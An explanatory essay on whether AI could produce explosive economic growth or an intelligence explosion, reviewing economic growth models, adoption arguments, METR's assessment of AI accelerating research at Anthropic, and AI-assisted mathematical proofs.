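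In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that extra agents mostly save time and help much less with harder problems. He acknowledges the most striking counterexample, in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Their combined time equals roughly 440 years of full-time work. But Naam points out that we can't tell from the number of agents how much the extra ones contributed. In the experiments he reviews, the gains from larger teams flatten quickly, though he would like more data.

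He also reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments. If research effort rose that slowly with the amount of AI, a ten-million-fold increase in AI would yield only about five times as much effort, and the decade would contain about 15 years of progress. This is probably too pessimistic for the period after parity, because OpenAI's models still needed human help and the number of experiments doesn't measure their quality.

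Under a milder discount, where research effort grows only with the square root of the number of AI systems, the conservative case would provide about 3,200 times as much effort instead of ten million times. That would be just enough for a century of progress in a decade, but less than the 10,000-fold increase needed with the allowance for experiments.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic assumption, which might apply if most remaining research had to happen one step at a time. They assume that the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount. If ideas don't also become harder to find, ten million times more effort raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, and they concede that their case "no longer seems clear". Their case is weaker than they suggest, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the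 end of the decade, and the formula gives about 70 years of progress over the full ten years.

### Whether efficiency keeps improving after parity

The conservative case also needs algorithms to become 10,000 times more efficient after parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that further scaling might bring diminishing returns, and this case assumes that training runs have stopped growing. But Ho and Whitfill pointed out that past algorithmic progress may have depended on larger training runs. If so, algorithms would improve more slowly once the runs stopped growing.

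The conservative case, however, assumes very little help from AI. Algorithms were improving about threefold a year when people did nearly all the research, but this case assumes they improve only 2.5-fold a year with millions of AI researchers available. A 10,000-fold gain is also well below the low end of Forethought's estimate of the total possible improvement, which is a millionfold.

Most of the required growth could come from chips. If efficiency stopped improving at parity and the computing power for running models doubled every year, research effort would still rise about 1,000-fold. The equation then gives about 80 years of progress in the decade. AI companies would have to find enough chips and electricity to sustain ten years of doubling, even after power shortages had halted the growth of training runs.

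Improvements in training also don't translate fully into lower running costs. In their main text, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. One of their footnotes points to a weaker relationship, in which halving that cost takes a fourfold gain. A 10,000-fold improvement in training efficiency would then cut running costs only 100-fold, and research effort in the conservative case would grow 100,000-fold instead of ten-million-fold. That would still produce about 175 years of progress. If research effort also grew only with the square root of the number of AI systems, the decade would bring about 60 years of progress, which is short of a century but six times the recent pace.

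## The case for gradual change

Many economists expect AI to transform the economy over decades instead of years. Sceptics of explosive growth make three claims that people often treat as one: that AI will never do every task, that it will spread slowly even to the tasks it can do, and that even an economy with no human workers would not grow explosively. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

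### Output limited by the slowest tasks

Suppose a product takes a worker 100 hours to make, spread over many tasks, all of them necessary. If AI does 90 hours of this work instantly and the other 10 hours don't speed up, the worker can make ten products in the time one used to take. Better AI can't raise output further unless it also speeds up the remaining 10 hours. If AI does only half of the work instantly, output doubles.

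Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model of the whole economy around this idea. Output *Y* depends on the amounts *Y*ᵢ of a fixed set of tasks:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

This extends the formula for researchers and chips to many inputs, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below one, every task is a "weak link", meaning that it would limit output even if there were an infinite amount of all the other tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based partly on evidence from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have responded to its falling price by spending a larger share on it.

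If AI made some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

where *s* is those tasks' share of total costs. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is one, and shares of 90% and 50% give the same tenfold and twofold gains as the example. With σ at 0.3, the gains are only 2.7-fold and 1.35-fold. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would add less than 1% to output. Unlimited free cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, would add less than a fifth.

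These gains are small partly because the calculation keeps the same number of people on the remaining tasks. In the 100-hour example, the worker moved to the slow tasks as soon as the others became instantaneous. Programmers and accountants could eventually move too, so the calculation is of little use for predicting the long run. Jones and Tonetti use it as a first step toward a fuller model in which workers do move.

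### Extrapolating 70 years of automation

To fit the fuller model to American history, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how much work machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far businesses had automated each one, decade by decade. The estimated automated share for private business overall was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did each year.

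Together with official productivity data, these figures imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Most growth came from giving more tasks to machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of the productivity growth that followed. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic", and the results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap in yearly improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

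The simulations add a feedback loop in which output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth.

The second simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where machines' annual rate of improvement was 9.5 percentage points higher than people's. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. In newer figures from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), growth in this case reaches 13% by 2040.

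Jones and Tonetti also derive a rough test of whether growth eventually explodes:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people at their tasks + automation rate/(1−σ)) ÷ yearly growth of output

Growth explodes if Φ is above one. With the historical automation rate, Φ is (0.5% + 1.43 × 1.7%) ÷ 3%, or about one. With the computer industry's rate of about 4%, it is about two. In the full model, Φ is 0.95 for the historical rate, just below the threshold, and growth eventually settles at 19% a year. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, which pushed the historical case over the threshold, but income in 2060 was still only about a fifth above its old trend. So a modest change in σ determines whether growth ever explodes in the model but makes little difference to the next few decades.

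The speed of automation matters far more. Halving the number of tasks left to people takes about 40 years at the historical rate and about 17 at the computer industry's rate. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives several reasons why AI could speed automation beyond either rate. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, but companies would have strong incentives to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also treats all ideas alike, so it gives no special role to AI that improves AI. And it leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.

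In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts that bottlenecks matter but expects AI and robots to outperform people at all economically necessary tasks by about 2030. After that, the bottlenecks would be things like energy, and the post forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Past data can't settle this disagreement, because they come from a period when no machine could learn most human jobs.

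### Tasks that only people can do

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may keep doing for decades, such as calming a confused patient with dementia at night or rewiring a renovated building. If even a few per cent of tasks always require people, growth in their model eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

Past forecasts of full automation have been too confident. Jones recalls Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, so automating it can make the rest more valuable.

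Some economists' forecasts now look dated as well. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, objects that a Nobel laureate's widely cited forecast, evidently Acemoglu's, was essentially based on AI keeping its 2023 abilities for ten years. The estimate is therefore little help in judging AI that can do most cognitive work.

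Binder's main reply to the bottleneck argument is that people freed from automated work can do the tasks AI can't. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labour. The arithmetic is the same as in the 100-hour example, but Binder treats the result as room to grow. He expects AI to have learned the last tasks by the time the economy has grown that much. If output doubled about every year, as he calculates for a fully automated economy, 20-fold growth would take a little over four years.

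The reply works only if people can switch to the tasks that remain. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, and a task that only a few specialists can do would hold up production much sooner. The reply also doesn't refute Jones and Tonetti's simulations, in which workers already move to the remaining tasks. But it does show that growth can be enormous even with a few tasks unautomated, provided that AI takes over the others quickly.

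It also matters which tasks are left to humans. Binder points out that an economy devoted to making machines, materials and energy needs construction and assembly but has little use for babysitters or lawyers. If AI never learned to look after children, childcare would become expensive relative to manufactured goods, but factories could keep expanding.

The cost of automation alone probably won't reserve any task for people forever. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that if companies can build machines that do all work at a fixed cost, however high, rising wages will eventually make the machines profitable. A permanent bottleneck therefore requires a task that no machine can do at any price, or one for which customers insist on a person, as they might in sport or religious services.

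### Slow adoption

People may go on doing a task for years after AI could take it over. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in an influential 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity. They divide the path from invention to social impact into four stages, each with its own speed limits. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt.

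The last stage is the hardest to predict because it often requires many parties to act together. In a follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Jones writes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so they think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis. They also expect gradual effects from AI that improves itself. Many of the obstacles are outside the AI system, in laws, organisations and habits, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction, because society can choose to keep such limits in place.

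Their evidence on how quickly people adopt AI is mixed. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which decides by itself when to reason, and use of reasoning rose sharply. This change in the product removed much of the delay at once.

Slow adoption would delay AI progress only if each advance depended on wide use of the previous one. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as an assumption of the essay. It may hold for AI that has to learn from experience in hospitals, courts or factories. It is much less plausible for AI research, because a company can use a new model in its own work before releasing it. A system that became superhuman at coding might also develop general skills that helped it learn other jobs with less practice. In that case, AI could advance a long way while most of the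 economy had changed little.

Binder argues that slow adoption would at worst postpone an industrial explosion. Generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. AI that can do an entire job might spread faster still, since adopting it would be more like hiring a skilled worker than learning to use a new machine. He expects regulation to slow adoption, but if one country banned automated factories, another could build them and gain a far larger industrial base. That pressure is much weaker in air traffic control, where passengers can't switch to a rival system. The argument that slow adoption will keep change gradual is therefore most convincing for public services and heavily regulated professions, and least convincing for AI companies and manufacturers that face strong competition.

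Gradual benefits could still come with sudden dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that benefits and risks both arise when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to intervene. Jones is less reassuring about the risks, because strengthening one link in a chain of essential links achieves little, but breaking one can do great damage. A single criminal with an AI that is superhuman at software could attack the financial system long before most businesses had reorganised around AI.

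### Growth without human workers

Jones and Tonetti accept that growth would explode once machines did every task. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion and set out the conditions. If machines can fully replace people, then

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* are the output of each. Building machines is now enough to increase output. If people save a fraction *s* of output and a fraction *d* of machines wears out each year, the stock of machines eventually grows by roughly *sA* − *d* a year. When *A* is constant, growth is exponential. When research keeps raising *A*, the growth rate itself rises.

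Automation wouldn't necessarily make growth fast. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, each dollar of capital supports about 40 cents of output a year, 5% of capital wears out annually, and the economy invests 20% of its output. If machines could produce the same output per dollar of capital without workers, the formula would give growth of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If their owners reinvested 80% of output, it would give 27%. They would have a strong reason to do so, since new factories would no longer need workers.

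In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, growth could rise dramatically without machines replacing people perfectly, but the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour would have to rise above one. Most estimates for today's economy are below that. It may be enough for the elasticity to pass one in the industries that make machines. Machines could then multiply quickly, though labour would still limit growth in consumption if people remained essential in making consumer goods. Automating research but not production has less certain effects, and might not raise growth dramatically by itself.

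Natural resources could also slow growth. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other fixed resources earn 5% of income and machines eventually earn the rest. Growth would fade without technical progress. If technology kept improving, output would grow 20 times as fast as technology (1/0.05), so technical progress of 1% a year would produce growth of 20%, compared with about 1.5% when machines earn a third of income. A resource that nothing could replace would eventually stop growth, but Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit is near, since humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers.

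In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond rejects forecasts of explosive economic growth, even with full automation. He expects an intelligence explosion to speed up science and technology considerably, but he struggles to imagine the economy growing by 30% a year for long.

His first objection is that the models' results depend too heavily on the exact value of one parameter, α. Output is proportional to *K*^α, and if α is even slightly below one, each additional machine adds less than the last and growth eventually slows. Trammell and Korinek's resource example largely answers this, because its α of 0.95 rules out infinite growth but still allows growth many times faster than today's.

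Some modellers argue that explosive growth is possible with α as low as 0.68, because new ideas make up for the diminishing returns. This threshold relies on an estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research, which brings the total to one. Hammond expects the returns to research to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough, and that fall would push the required α back up towards one. The objection is strong against models that rely on research, but much weaker against an economy that grows by making more of the machines it can already build.

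Hammond also compares AI workers to the migrants in Qatar, who are so numerous that an extra one adds little. But Trammell and Korinek note that a larger workforce need not lower anyone's productivity once the supply of tools and buildings has caught up, and an automated economy could build those along with the workers.

Hammond's argument about consumers is harder to dismiss. A pizzeria that keeps improving its productivity eventually runs out of people who want more pizza. He expects that if the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would exceed demand and profits would collapse. People with plenty of goods might also spend more of their money on services from other people, which would hold down GDP growth.

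Demand could take a long time to run out, because Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output. He forecasts physical production rather than GDP, and expects countries and companies to reinvest most of what they make to keep up with rivals. Governments competing for military power could keep buying machines well after consumers had enough. Hammond's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that GDP would grow by 30% a year indefinitely, but a weaker reason to doubt that factories could multiply many times over before demand ran out.

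## Whether AI is speeding up its own research

A software explosion would start inside AI companies, and until 2026 outsiders could see very little of what happened inside them. That year Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published figures on how well AI does their research work, and Anthropic let an outside organisation study its internal data for 11 weeks. AI now does a good deal of the research work and probably speeds it up. The evidence that this speed-up could keep growing by itself is much weaker.

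### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much research Claude, the company's AI model, carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reviews Slack messages and other internal records and grades the work on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

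Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research labour would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A larger speed-up would have to come from the work that people and AI do together, which is still most of the total.

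*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, which works on AI safety. On that extrapolation, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of it was, which seems unlikely because AI usually takes over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check first.

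Early results on harder work are mixed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on an open-ended AI safety problem. They closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the target, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But the copies worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people working a normal week, and used $18,000 of computing power. The problem also came with a score to improve, which many research problems lack.

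Another experiment tested judgement more directly by comparing Claude's choice of next step with human researchers' choices at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, found that models showed much weaker judgement when it tested them on its own kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They fell similarly short when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work.

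### Long tasks on tests, short tasks at work

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

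Records from AI companies suggest that researchers can't hand over 27-hour jobs and get back good work half the time, which would let them delegate a large part of a project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours.

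Some of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes, but an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times as fast. That leaves a three- or fourfold gap, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain.

Naam's point about the trend is more damaging to the forecasts. A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, which would take about 18 months at METR's rate. But between June and October 2026, the tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI lengthened much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The period is short and the pace may change, but the slower growth is a good reason not to treat the benchmark trend as a schedule for automating research.

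Short tasks can still speed up research considerably. An agent that often fails saves time whenever a researcher can check its work quickly. In her podcast, Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, quotes an Anthropic researcher who had seen colleagues find very promising directions simply because they could throw ten ideas at Claude and see what worked. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop in which AI builds better AI.)

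### Why eight times as much code isn't eight times as much research

Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code in May 2026. Each contributor to the company's software also added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

A standard economic formula gives a rough idea of what that is worth. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and the value *V* of their research depends equally on code *C* and on everything else *N*, such as reading, thinking and planning experiments:

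*V* = *C*^½ × *N*^½

If *C* rises eightfold and *N* stays the same, *V* rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

Code might matter less than this formula implies. In the extreme case, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. A researcher who no longer had to spend time coding could then do at most twice as much other work, and so could use at most twice as much code. Anthropic's researchers produce eight times as much code, so either the extra code is worth having or they are producing a lot that nobody needs.

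AI probably leads developers both to write more code for each job and to build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, because writing code now takes less effort. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per job when they could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 2.6.

Research needs computing power as well as labour. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that when computing power stays fixed, the pace of AI research is roughly proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.55. The table applies his exponent to three assumptions about Anthropic's extra code. The third row halves the amount of useful code again, only as an illustration.

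| Assumption | Useful code per researcher | Research output per researcher | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| AI uses 1.8 times as many lines | 4.4× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| The same, and half the code is useless | 2.2× | 1.5× | 1.2× |

So eight times as much code might make research only 20% faster. All three results would be higher if AI also helped with the rest of the job.

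Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work don't settle whether AI is speeding up research. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%, partly because they had little experience with it.

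In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing, and counting a missing answer as a negative one. A larger survey by METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. Someone who uses AI to finish tasks that weren't worth doing gains a lot of speed but little value.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 people at the company and studied internal data on test scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

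The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

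METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.8-fold, which matches the top row of the table. The match is partly luck, since that row assumes none of the extra code is wasted, but the estimates are at least compatible.

Outsiders cannot check the most important part of METR's case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR says much of the redacted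 evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Critics can therefore test only the public scores. Ord points out that Mythos, a 2026 Claude model, came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for this jump, Ord finds progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. A blogger redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well.

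The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. It had trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the change. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025, perhaps because the company got the same gain from reasoning a year later.

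This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI's help probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, METR thought that a new batch of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that neither could explain why it lasted. That is a weak reply to nostalgebraist, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted.

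The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives the better answer that METR relied mainly on the redacted evidence rather than the scores. This is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but outsiders have to take that judgement on trust.

Analysts also disagree about the role of inputs. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out only one of these inputs, training compute.

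The public evidence supports a speed-up by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but how much of it is due to AI is uncertain. The speed-up applies mainly to work that computers can grade. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. The scores could also understate progress. Rodriguez notes that AI's mathematics scores haven't accelerated much, even though AI has been solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

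Anthropic's own threshold for this kind of acceleration is AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two, but Rodriguez reports that METR got a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

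In a November filing for its share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met the two-years-in-one threshold. It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement matters for what the company has promised to do next, but it adds little to METR's measurement.

### Whether the gain could sustain itself

A company that has doubled its pace of progress may stay at the new pace. For an intelligence explosion to start, the extra progress has to speed up later progress by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

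If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in the year to October 2026 and now works at twice its old pace. That is consistent with at least three futures. If AI's help stays at its present level, the pace in October 2027 will still be twice the old one. If every further two years' worth of progress adds as much speed as the last two did, the pace will grow exponentially and reach about 3.3 times the old one by then. If every two years' worth of progress doubles the pace, it will reach about 6.5 times the old one by then and would in theory become infinite five months later.

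Rodriguez describes something like the last case, with two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three. The public scores look more like the first case. As nostalgebraist notes, their trend line bends once in late 2025 and is roughly straight before and after, whereas a strong feedback loop should produce a line that keeps getting steeper. However, one year includes only a handful of models, too few to rule out a gentle curve, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

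To meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration without extra people or chips, AI's effect on research productivity would need to be roughly two-thirds larger than they estimate. The gap is small enough that better models could close it, but faster progress doesn't prove that the loop is already strong enough.

Greenblatt's exponent similarly implies that, with computing power fixed, each doubling of the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times as much research labour. Anthropic has kept adding chips, so we can't tell from its recent record how fast it would progress without adding more.

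A shortage of human attention may slow AI research before a shortage of chips does. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week. In response, staff have built tools to monitor the agents, and the company now puts more weight on judgement when it hires.

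More agents would therefore help only if each needed less checking, which is why the tests of judgement matter so much for the feedback loop. If models keep improving at choosing the next experiment, researchers can stop reading most of the output, which would remove the main limit. But extra agents will mostly produce more for people to read if models remain as poor at designing useful work as they were in METR's test.

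METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, data and the computing power for training and experiments, and saw no evidence that any would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in that finding, because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information. Even if the finding is right, progress could continue without continuing to accelerate.

### Forecasts after METR's report

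METR's report led many forecasters to expect an intelligence explosion sooner. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one or two years. Shlegeris puts the chance that a company builds superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

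In November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. Everyone who contributed to the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Previously, even the contributor who expected this soonest had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at only 50%. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

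Their own scenario, *AI 2027*, has a mixed record so far. Rodriguez points out that it didn't have research going twice as fast until early 2027, so Anthropic may be a few months ahead of it. But Naam calculates that the real research tasks AI can handle now are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario predicted. Its authors had warned that benchmark tasks and real ones might differ a lot. If research can double in speed while AI still struggles with half-hour tasks, the speed-up probably comes from people who use AI well, and it is little evidence of when AI could do without them.

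The new forecasts also depend mainly on an estimate for one company. If Ord or nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic's scores, much of the case for earlier dates disappears. The forecasts seem too confident, because the evidence fits a one-off gain almost as well as a feedback loop. But even a 10% chance of such a loop starting in 2027 would be alarming.

Better measurements could narrow the disagreement quickly. Companies could publish how fast their algorithms are improving for a given amount of computing power, which would separate gains due to better research from those due to bigger budgets. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of this, but the company redacted them. METR's 2025 trial showed how badly people judge their own speed, so companies could also randomly assign some teams to use last year's models and compare their discoveries with those of other teams.

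The simplest check would be to repeat METR's assessment in October 2027. Paces of 2, 3.3 and 6.5 are far enough apart that even a rough measurement should distinguish 2 from 6.5. METR would need harder tests by then, because the best models already score close to full marks on many of the current ones.

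## How far science depends on experiments

How much AI could speed up science depends on how far each field can get by thought and computation. Mathematics should be among the fastest fields to advance, since a proof needs no experiments and a computer can check it. Testing a cancer drug is at the other extreme, because doctors have to wait to see how long their patients live.

### Mathematics and computer science in 2026

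In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) contain precise information about how often prime numbers occur. Some zeros lie at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis states that all the others have real part ½. In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. The attempt failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports progress on a related problem. The share of zeros outside the negative even integers that mathematicians could prove have real part ½ rose from 41.6% to 67.2%.

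On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a full proof that he had found with Claude. Few people had expected it so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics beyond his command, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Outsiders can't divide the credit more precisely because, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes, he hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used.

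Alpöge wrote the proof with Claude in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. It is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks every logical step, and that programmers have written several versions of it, which are unlikely to share a bug. The organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof within a day, but a rival 900-page proof, which Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI, will take months to check. TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* reports that readers using AI have found potential problems in Masullo's proof.

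Understanding Alpöge's proof will take much longer than checking it did. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians know it is correct but don't know what it is. This matters for further progress because most of them already believed the hypothesis and hoped a proof would supply new ideas. OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version had combined many familiar ideas. At first glance, Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought the ingredients of Alpöge's proof were completely different, but his colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was new.

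In two other projects, AI checked proofs that people had already found. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and mathematicians expected to spend years rewriting it in a form that a computer could check. According to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, with occasional instructions from one researcher. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform, built by researchers at Columbia University, that kept a map of the theorems still to prove.

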